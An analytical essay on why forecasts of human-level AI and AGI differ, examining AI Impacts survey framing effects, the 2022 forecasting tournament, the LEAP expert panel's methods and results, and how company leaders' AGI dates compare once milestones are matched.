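These results are dated, because the respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the models in use today. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but as of October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the new results as "coming soon".

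### Why the gap is puzzling

The HLMI question covers every task and the full automation question covers every occupation, but the two are otherwise much alike. Both include instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The researchers judged full automation of labour (FAOL) less likely than HLMI by a given year and gave it a later median date. Yet HLMI seems to imply full automation, or at least to come very close. Surgeons, for example, examine patients, operate on them, and talk to their families, and machines that can do every task can do each of these. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say that they do not know the reason. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024),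 discusses it under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL", but the journal version replaces "Framing effect" with "Differences" in the heading.

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation appears in the raw survey answers, so it isn't only a product of curve fitting. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, which put the two milestones 69 years apart. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. Among respondents asked for the year of an even chance, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for full automation, a gap of 50 years. Among those asked for a probability for the next 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for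 full automation.

Averaging makes the 2116 date hard to interpret. When Adamczewski plotted respondents' probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, they formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. An average of 50% describes hardly anyone in such a group. The date can also move a long way if a modest share of respondents switches from one cluster to the other, which may be part of why it moved 48 years earlier between two surveys.

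### Tasks, warm-up questions and unsteady answers

Perhaps researchers think an occupation involves something that no list of tasks captures, such as responsibility for the result. The paper's chart of the 2023 answers gives this some support, since two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, come later than HLMI. Despite the instruction, some respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, as Sarma and colleagues did.

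But one of the individual tasks shows the same oddity. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists the 2023 forecast for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, as 27 years, or 2050. That is three years after machines were expected to be able to do every task. No theory about occupations can explain this. A simpler explanation may be that people who read "every task" think of ordinary tasks, and think of the hardest ones only when they are asked about them specifically.

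Including the hardest tasks in a milestone can make its date much later. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so the last nine percentage points added 25 years. If some readers of the HLMI question treat "every" as "nearly every", that alone could bring their dates forward by decades. The threshold also matters for company definitions such as OpenAI's, which requires only "most" economically valuable work.

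The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics, and date that. After giving a date for one of the last jobs, they could not consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. Respondents were not asked these questions before the HLMI question.

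The HLMI question did have an instruction that the other lacked, which was to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. People who dated full automation were free to allow for wars and other disasters. This should push the date back, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't do much of the work. When Adamczewski applied the original method, full automation reached a 20% chance in 2051, by which time HLMI had already passed 50%. Suppose that respondents thought HLMI would bring full automation with it, and that only a disruption could stop HLMI from arriving on schedule. Then

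P(full automation by 2051) ≥ P(HLMI by 2051 | no disruption) × P(no disruption by 2051),

or 20% ≥ 50% × P(no disruption). The chance of avoiding a disruption could be at most 40%. Researchers would have had to put at least a 60% chance on a major breakdown of science within 28 years, which seems far too high.

The remaining possibility is that the answers are unreliable, and there is plenty of evidence that they are. In 2023, 206 participants gave at least one set of answers in which the chance that a milestone had been reached went *down* as time passed, and Grace and colleagues had to discard those answers. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. But random error would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain why the same milestone was placed more than 60 years later than the other in all three surveys. Unreliability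 explains the gap only if people have no settled date and work one out from whatever the question has brought to mind.

If so, the warm-up questions and the loose reading of "every task" are probably the main causes, and they matter so much because opinion is unsettled. The survey can't confirm this, because the wording, the instruction and the warm-up all changed together. One test would be to ask a random half of the HLMI group about the same list of occupations first. If their dates moved most of the way to 2116, the word "occupation" would explain little of the difference.

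Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gives a median of 19 years until the area reaches human level. That is much closer to the researchers' forecast for HLMI (24 years, or 2047) than to their forecast for full automation (93 years). The comparison is weak evidence, since an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything else.

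### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the timing questions. They asked a random half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half how likely it was to arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a definite forecast should describe the same probability curve either way.

Counting from 2023, the people who supplied years reached an even chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040), and those who supplied probabilities reached it in 34 (2057). Sarma and colleagues say effects of this kind shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, but the difference is 17 years in the paper and about 20 in the raw medians that Adamczewski reports. The difference was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

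This result is easier to interpret than the 69-year gap. Both halves were given the same definition of HLMI, and respondents were assigned to them at random, so none of the 17-year difference can come from forecasting different milestones or from two communities holding different beliefs.

A journalist could therefore take three dates for human-level AI from one survey, 2040, 2057 and 2116, without misquoting anyone. Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question, pools the answers with equal weight, averages them by a different method, and gets a fourth date, 2073. In practice nearly everyone quotes 2047. Adamczewski checked 20 articles citing the preprint and found that seven gave a date for either milestone, six of them only for HLMI and one for both. When somebody contrasts "what AI researchers expect" with another community's view, the size of the difference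 depends a good deal on this habit of quoting only the HLMI date.

### The same forecasters on AGI and on growth

HLMI and full automation are nearly the same event, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, included two milestones that are clearly different. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate shorter-range forecasts). They worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons, so they should have considered their answers more carefully than people taking a 16-minute survey. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

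Participants were asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. They were also asked whether, in some year by 2100, the world's real GDP would be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier full year. The organisers asked for the probability of such growth by 2100, not its date, so the two milestones have to be compared in percentages. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives medians for the participants who also completed a follow-up survey. The last three rows of the table come from that follow-up, which defined "AGI" as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change.

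| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.9% | 86% | 87% |
| 15% world growth by 2100 | 2.75% | 16.9% | 25% |
| Follow-up: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Follow-up: 15% world growth by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Follow-up: 15% world growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

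The tournament's figures for all experts come from only 10 to 14 people, and its figures for domain experts come from only five. About 30 superforecasters answered each question. The follow-up had 78 superforecasters and nearly 60 experts, including 23 domain experts.

In the tournament, changing the milestone from Bostrom's announcement to 15% growth lowered the probability for 2100 by 72 points among superforecasters, 69 among all experts and 62 among domain experts. Changing the group while keeping the milestone moved it by at most about 22 points. Superforecasters could say, without contradicting themselves, that AGI will probably arrive this century and that explosive growth almost certainly will not.

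This gap reflects a belief about the world as well as a choice of words. If 15% growth can't happen without AGI, dividing the median probability of that growth by the median probability of AGI gives a rough chance of the growth by 2100, given that AGI arrives by then. That chance is about 4% for superforecasters, 20% for all experts and 29% for domain experts. The groups therefore differ proportionally much more on what AGI would do to the economy than on whether Bostrom will announce it.

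The dates also moved between two AGI milestones that don't involve growth. Participants forecast when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test (where judges try to expose the machine) and learning a classic Atari game. The median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. A straight line between the full groups' probabilities for 2050 and 2100 puts Bostrom's announcement at about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts, roughly 17 and 10 years after the tests.

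Even this careful group was sometimes inconsistent. The follow-up asked about 15% growth twice using the same definition, once by 2070 under the name "transformative AI" and once by 2100 without the name. Any growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later deadline can't be less likely. Yet all three groups gave it a lower median probability, with domain experts giving 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. Perhaps the name "transformative AI" made people think of ways the growth could happen. The follow-up offered no incentives and no discussion, which may have made such inconsistencies more common.

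### A comparison from 2026

More recent figures come from LEAP, which asked one panel about several AI milestones between April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050. LEAP defines AGI as commercially available AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters gave slightly earlier medians of 2028 and 2047, so the two milestones were about 20 years apart for each group.

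The true interval is probably longer. The 2050 date is conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave this an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and a straight line between those points crosses 62.5% in about 2057. That would make the interval about 27 years.

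Unlike HLMI and full automation, these two milestones differ greatly in content, so it isn't surprising that one comes first. A system could handle a day's programming and still be useless to an architect or a lawyer. The difference between the milestones can reasonably account for most of the 20- or 27-year gap.

### How much of a headline gap this could explain

Hassabis's date for AGI, 2028 or 2029, is about 18 years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI, 2047. The researchers' answers moved by nearly as much when only the form of the question changed, and by far more when "tasks" became "occupations". A difference in milestones could easily account for the whole gap between company leaders and economists, or between either group and a survey.

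AI Impacts surveyed only one community, so its results don't show that any particular gap between communities comes from differing definitions. Two groups could each put full automation 70 years later than HLMI and still disagree by 30 years about both milestones.

The subtraction also assumes that each group has a date for each milestone, which is doubtful for the researchers. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree, and the 17-year effect supports the purists' view. If one survey asks economists for probabilities and another asks engineers for years, their answers could differ by that much even if their views are identical. A fair comparison of communities has to use the same form of question as well as the same milestone.

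## Do the communities disagree when they are asked the same question?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) meets both conditions. Roughly every month since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has sent one set of five or six questions to computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public. Everyone gets the same wording and answer format.

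### Who is on the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They invited highly cited AI researchers and people who had written top-rated conference papers. They found economists through citations of work on AI and technology, attendance at conferences on the economics of AI, and a standing panel of prominent American economists. They drew company staff from the contributors to leading models and from heavily funded AI firms, and policy researchers from think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Invitees could also recommend colleagues, which added 172 names.

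By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Thirty of the economists worked at top-50 economics institutions. Only 20 of the 76 industry staff worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The surveys also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

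Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with the 16 minutes AI Impacts asked of its respondents. Panellists also write down their reasons.

Before answering, panellists see background information, any past figures, and the rules the organisers will use to decide the outcome. When a question asks for a quantity, they give three numbers. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, with a one-in-four chance of 8% or less and a one-in-four chance of 35% or more. If no outside statistic can settle a question, the organisers settle it by polling the panel.

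### Four professions, 408 comparisons

To compare the professions, Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts from the first three surveys for which it was clear whether a higher or lower number meant more AI progress. These came from only 14 questions, because a question that asks for three numbers at each of three dates counts as nine forecasts. The four professions form six pairs, which gives 68 × 6 = 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%). Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions largely predict similar futures, which casts doubt on the popular view that economists are sceptical and company staff optimistic.

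At the 5% level, a test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when two groups hold the same views. Four professions with identical views would therefore produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons, but the panel produced 32. If the comparisons were independent, 32 or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and Murphy and colleagues would be generous in calling the result "similar to what you would expect from chance".

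But the comparisons are far from independent. Somebody who expects a lot of driverless cars in 2027 will expect a lot in 2030 too, and if the economists in the sample are unusual, they will stand out in three of the six pairs. If all the forecasts from one question rise and fall together, there are effectively only 14 × 6 = 84 comparisons. Chance alone would then typically move the share of significant results by about 2.4 percentage points either way, so 7.8% would not be very surprising. Some of the 32 differences may be real, but we can't tell which from the total.

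Conversely, the test may have missed real differences. Murphy and colleagues warn that comparisons between subsets of their experts have less statistical power, so they are less likely to detect a true difference. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers answered the second survey.

One way to compare the groups is to pair every economist with every member of the industry group and count how often each side gives the higher forecast. If industry staff are higher in 58% of pairs and economists in 42%, the gap, which statisticians call Cliff's delta, is 16 points. With 60 people in each group, the observed gap has to reach about 21 points to be statistically significant. A rough calculation suggests that the test would miss a true gap of 16 points about two times in three, but catch one of 30 points about four times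 in five.

Murphy and colleagues found an average gap of sixteen points between experts and the public, with experts expecting faster progress. If every pair of professions differed by that much, about a third of the 408 comparisons should have been significant. Only 7.8% were, so the typical gap between professions is probably well below the gap between experts and the public. There could still be a few large gaps between professions on particular questions.

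The choice of questions also limits the result. None of the 68 forecasts is a date for AGI. They cover subjects such as mathematics scores, electricity use and investment, and none looks beyond 2040, so two professions could agree on all of them and still give dates for AGI that are 20 years apart. Murphy and colleagues also left out questions about employment, since it isn't obvious whether faster AI progress means more jobs or fewer. That is reasonable, but economists might have disagreed with the other groups about employment.

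One later survey allows a comparison by profession on something closer to AGI. In February 2026, LEAP panellists considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures by itself. The median figure for this scenario was 15% among computer scientists, 20% among economists and 23% among industry and policy staff combined. Economists were thus slightly more inclined towards the rapid scenario than computer scientists, but the middle halves of the groups' answers overlapped almost completely. Critics have disputed whether LEAP's scenario figures are probabilities.

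### Disagreement within the professions

Individual experts disagree widely even where the professions agree, and one dismissed the rapid scenario as "unhinged". In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less. The survey also asked what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The top quarter of experts gave central forecasts of at least 50%, and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

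Because panellists give a range as well as a central forecast, Murphy and colleagues can separate disagreement between experts from the uncertainty that each expert admits to. They use the identity

total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts.

The total variance in the experts' forecasts combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. Across the questions that allowed the calculation, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%, so experts differed from one another about as much as they were individually uncertain about the outcome.

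That 51% covers all the experts together, but little of it can come from differences between professions. Suppose two professions of equal size differed by 30 points on the pairing measure, a gap the test would usually have detected. If answers follow a bell curve, profession would explain only about 7% of the variance between individuals' forecasts. The other 93% would be disagreement among economists or among computer scientists, and either group could include both people who forecast rapid progress and people who forecast very little.

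### The AGI question of 2026

The survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which produced the 2050 date discussed earlier, came closest to asking these communities for an AGI date. Panellists gave the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen if it did. In brief, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as commercially available AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost.

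Since the median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80%, the overall chance by any year is 80% of the conditional figure.

| Year | Experts' chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, as calculated earlier. That date is approximate because the median 80% and the median 2050 may come from different people. Comparing a company leader's unconditional date with LEAP's conditional 2050, rather than with 2057, understates the gap by several years.

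Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047. Their overall chance by that year is therefore 40%, against about 35% for the experts. The gap was much larger in the 2022 tournament, where experts gave AGI by 2050 more than twice the chance that superforecasters did. The newer forecasts show that superforecasters are not reliably the more sceptical group, but they can't establish that the two groups converged, because both the people and the milestone have changed since 2022.

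Respondents may have read a different definition from the one above. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard of skill than the main text sets, so a cheap system that beat nine lawyers in ten, but not the best one, could meet the main text's definition and fail the footnote's. The footnote also drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation, so a system that beat the world's best lawyers and accountants at 20 times their price could meet only the footnote's definition.

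The main text is more likely to be right, because it is as detailed as a survey question would be and the post explicitly ties the 80% to "this definition". The post doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters a good deal when comparing 2050 with a date from elsewhere, but less when comparing experts with superforecasters, provided both groups saw the same wording.

The post gives no AGI dates for the separate professions or for the public. According to Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, the respondents were 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. Dividing the experts among four professions would leave about 50 in each, so even a fairly large difference in their AGI dates would be hard to detect. Summaries of the next two surveys, both by the Forecasting Research Institute, contain no newer AGI date and no results by profession. These surveys are *Forecasting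 Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

The agreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't make 2050 more likely to be right, since both groups can make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups again gave similar answers to most questions in a survey at the end of 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

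### Superforecasters and the public

On the 68 forecasts from 2025, superforecasters did not differ significantly from experts in 69% of cases. They predicted significantly less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The public predicted significantly less progress than experts in 71%, significantly more in 21%, and did not differ significantly in 9%.

The difference between that 9% and the 92% of comparisons in which two professions did not differ significantly exaggerates the contrast, because the second survey was so large. With 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public, a gap of about 8 points is enough for significance. The size of the gaps is better evidence. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The gap was also large in spring 2026, when the public expected AI to master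 eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than the experts did.

The table gives median forecasts from several surveys. The drug and driverless-car figures come from Murphy and colleagues, and the rest from the Forecasting Research Institute's later summaries.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
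| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of very large data centres, 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with at most five staff each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public usually expects less to happen, or expects it later, but not on every question. It gives the earliest date for tiny companies reaching enormous valuations, and its average figure for the rapid scenario in 2025 was 26%, compared with 23% for the experts. It also expects more than the superforecasters do on driverless cars.

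Careless answers don't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues had earlier forecasting records for 832 of the public participants and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half. Neither half consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

The institute asked panellists about AI's overall effect on society by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, and their answers give the clearest view of how the groups' views have changed. Panellists divided their probability among levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

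In spring 2026 the experts' average probabilities were 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters gave almost identical averages of 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, while the gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so a fraction of a level can mean a large difference in impact.

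These ratings measure expected impact, and a person can give a low rating because they doubt the technology or doubt that it will be widely adopted. The public's lower rating may therefore not mean that people expect any particular capability to arrive later.

### An earlier survey of four groups

Long before LEAP, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question about when HLMI would arrive. Their surveys, run in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined HLMI as AI that can do most human professions, which is an easier standard than doing every task.

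The four groups had quite different reputations. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of its members were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second had attended conferences on AGI. The third was the Greek association of AI researchers, and the fourth was a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
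|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

The groups' median dates for a 50% chance span only ten years, and the AGI enthusiasts' median was eight years earlier than the philosophers'. Individual answers varied far more within each group, with standard deviations of 110 to 200 years, though a few very distant dates inflate these figures. As in LEAP, knowing someone's community did little to help predict their date.

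The groups disagreed more about what would happen after HLMI. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% among people from the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome for humanity, compared with 8% from the most-cited authors. Similarly, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament shared a date for a machine but disagreed about the growth that would follow.

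This survey is weaker evidence than LEAP because it included no separate samples of economists, company staff or policymakers, and two of its groups had fewer than 30 respondents. It also shows how much a pooled date can depend on who replies. The overall median was 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' median, and people from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses.

### Are the panellists typical?

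People who agree to answer questions about AI every month may think differently from colleagues who decline. Murphy and colleagues' recruitment lists, excluding personal recommendations, had about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed a survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry.

Respondents were more likely than invitees to have ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good (28% compared with 14%), and less likely to work at the top AI laboratories (8% compared with 18%). Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones. The typical expert forecast didn't change, and the largest shift was 0.38 of a standard deviation.

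This is reassuring about the traits they measured, which also included age, experience and education. But weighting can't correct for differences among people who match on those traits. Suppose that laboratory staff who join the panel give some event a 20% chance on average, while those who decline would give it 50%. Doubling the weight of those who joined would double the influence of the 20% figure without bringing the estimate any closer to the truth.

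Another problem with the comparison between professions is that the 408 tests used unweighted answers. If many people with ties to effective altruism joined from several professions, the samples might resemble one another more than the professions do. The choice of economists could have a similar effect. Many were on the lists because they study AI, and they may have more in common with computer scientists than with economists who work on pensions. LEAP's evidence is therefore stronger for the economists a government would consult about AI than for economists in general.

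Selection could have created agreement where none existed only if it removed the typical members of at least one profession and left people who happen to match the others. If it had made every group more optimistic by the same amount, the differences between professions would remain. Such selection is most plausible for AI companies, where the response rate was lowest and 20 people represent five of the leading firms. A belief in very short timelines could be common inside those firms and barely show up in LEAP's industry group.

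## How far are AI company leaders from expert panels once milestones are matched?

The forecasts of LEAP's industry group largely match those of the other professions, but they don't show how far AI company leaders are from expert panels. Only 20 of the group's 76 members worked at five leading AI companies when the panel was introduced. If all 20 shared their chief executives' dates and the other 56 answered like everyone else on the panel, the group's median would be about the 18th most bullish answer among those 56, which would probably be fairly ordinary.

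The leaders' dates have to come from their public statements, each paired with the nearest milestone that a panel has forecast. For most of them, that milestone is AGI as LEAP defines it, a system that beats nine in ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave such a system an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by 2057.

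The leaders' forecasts are for earlier years, for which the panel's published figures show only that the probability is at most 20%. If the probability rose in a straight line from zero in spring 2026 to 20% in 2039, it would increase by about 1.5 percentage points a year, reaching roughly 2.5% by the end of 2027 and 8% by spring 2031.

### Forecasts for milestones at least as hard as the panel's

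Hassabis brought his AGI forecast forward twice in 2026. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years. In June he narrowed this to three to five years, give or take at most a year, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* it would take two to three years. The midpoint of that last range is April 2029.

Hassabis expects AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities and, unlike current models, to reason consistently and come up with original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). A system could outperform nine in ten accountants, lawyers and physicists without having an important original idea, so he appears to require at least as much ability as LEAP does.

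LEAP's definition is also stricter in requiring that the system be on sale at a limited price and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. Nobody has measured how long these conditions would delay the date, but three years seems a generous allowance, since companies usually sell their models within months of building them. Subtracting three years from the 28-year gap between 2029 and 2057 leaves about 25 years, none of which can come from Hassabis having an easier kind of AI in mind.

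The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts dates as early as the company leaders' and defines its milestones better, though it isn't an AI company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's latest forecasts. It defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters' probabilities that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

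TED-AI has to beat the best experts at virtually all tasks, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile at 90% of them. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, an easier standard but still close to LEAP's. The panel's rough 2.5% for the end of 2027 is therefore more than 30 percentage points below even the lowest of their forecasts. If 50% fairly summarizes their range, their median is around the end of 2027, which is 29 years before the panel's, or 26 years before it once the three-year allowance is subtracted.

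These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, whereas LEAP's panellists could allow for a slowdown. If a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would certainly prevent TED-AI from arriving before 2028, the range would fall to between 18% and 33%, still at least seven times the panel's figure.

Technical assumptions also matter, though on a smaller scale. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the group's model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether research has real value outside the laboratory. The variant gives a date of February 2029 for TED-AI, compared with June 2027 under the original model's faster rate of improvement. This 20-month difference is significant in a debate about 2027 but small compared with the 26-year gap.

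### Legg's easier milestone

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His median therefore falls in 2027, 30 years before the panel's.

LEAP's AGI needs much more skill than minimal AGI, which only has to match typical people. Most people can't do a lawyer's job at all, let alone better than nine lawyers in ten. Legg's test is stricter in one way, since a system that fails a single task is disqualified, while LEAP's AGI may fail a tenth of them. LEAP's milestone still looks harder overall, so some of the 30-year gap comes from the difference in milestones.

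Legg's other forecast puts an upper limit on that difference. According to The Decoder, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI includes exceptional achievements, so it requires more than LEAP's definition does. Legg should therefore expect the abilities in LEAP's definition by about 2033 at the latest, or 2036 with the three-year allowance for price, sale and recognition. The choice of milestone accounts for at most nine of the 30 years, which leaves at least 21.

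This calculation compares Legg and the panel on LEAP's AGI. We can't do the same for minimal AGI, Legg's own milestone, because the panel gave no date for it. If the panellists think an AI with ordinary human abilities will arrive in the 2030s and then take decades to become a good architect, their disagreement with Legg about minimal AGI could be quite small.

### Amodei and the automation of research

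Amodei most recently said, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that powerful AI is likely to arrive if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Anthropic had earlier forecast it for early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* states that forecast more precisely and gives it a probability of only about 6%.

Amodei defines powerful AI by comparison with Nobel Prize winners, so it doesn't match LEAP's AGI well. An AI that is brilliant at biology might fail at a tenth of an insurance adjuster's job, and one that performs well in every office might never reach the level of a Nobel Prize winner. LEAP's "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, is a closer match. The median figures for this scenario ranged from 15% to 23% across professions.

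Suppose "likely" means an 80% chance, and powerful AI has no chance unless scaling continues. A 20% chance of powerful AI would then imply only a 25% chance that scaling continues. LEAP's panellists don't seem that pessimistic about scaling. When they answered in spring 2026, AI could do software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach eight hours by 2030. So they probably doubt that another year or two of scaling would be enough to produce powerful AI. Their disagreement with Amodei is real, but we can't express it in years without a probability from him, and LEAP's scenario figures may not be probabilities.

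The other milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, defined an SAR as a system that could do the best human AI researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Under the newer definition, human researchers could still be useful after an SAR arrives, because the comparison is with humans working without AI.

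All the authors now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The published summaries of LEAP's surveys give no date for a milestone this specific. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked when machines could do an AI researcher's job better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was later than 2047. That suggests a gap of at least 20 years for a milestone no harder than an SAR, but the survey is three years old.

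LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks is more recent but covers a much easier milestone. An SAR would presumably succeed at most such tasks, so nobody should expect an SAR before AI can do them. The median dates for these tasks were 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Superforecasters should therefore expect an SAR at least one year later than the AI Futures Project does, and experts at least three years later. The true differences could be far larger.

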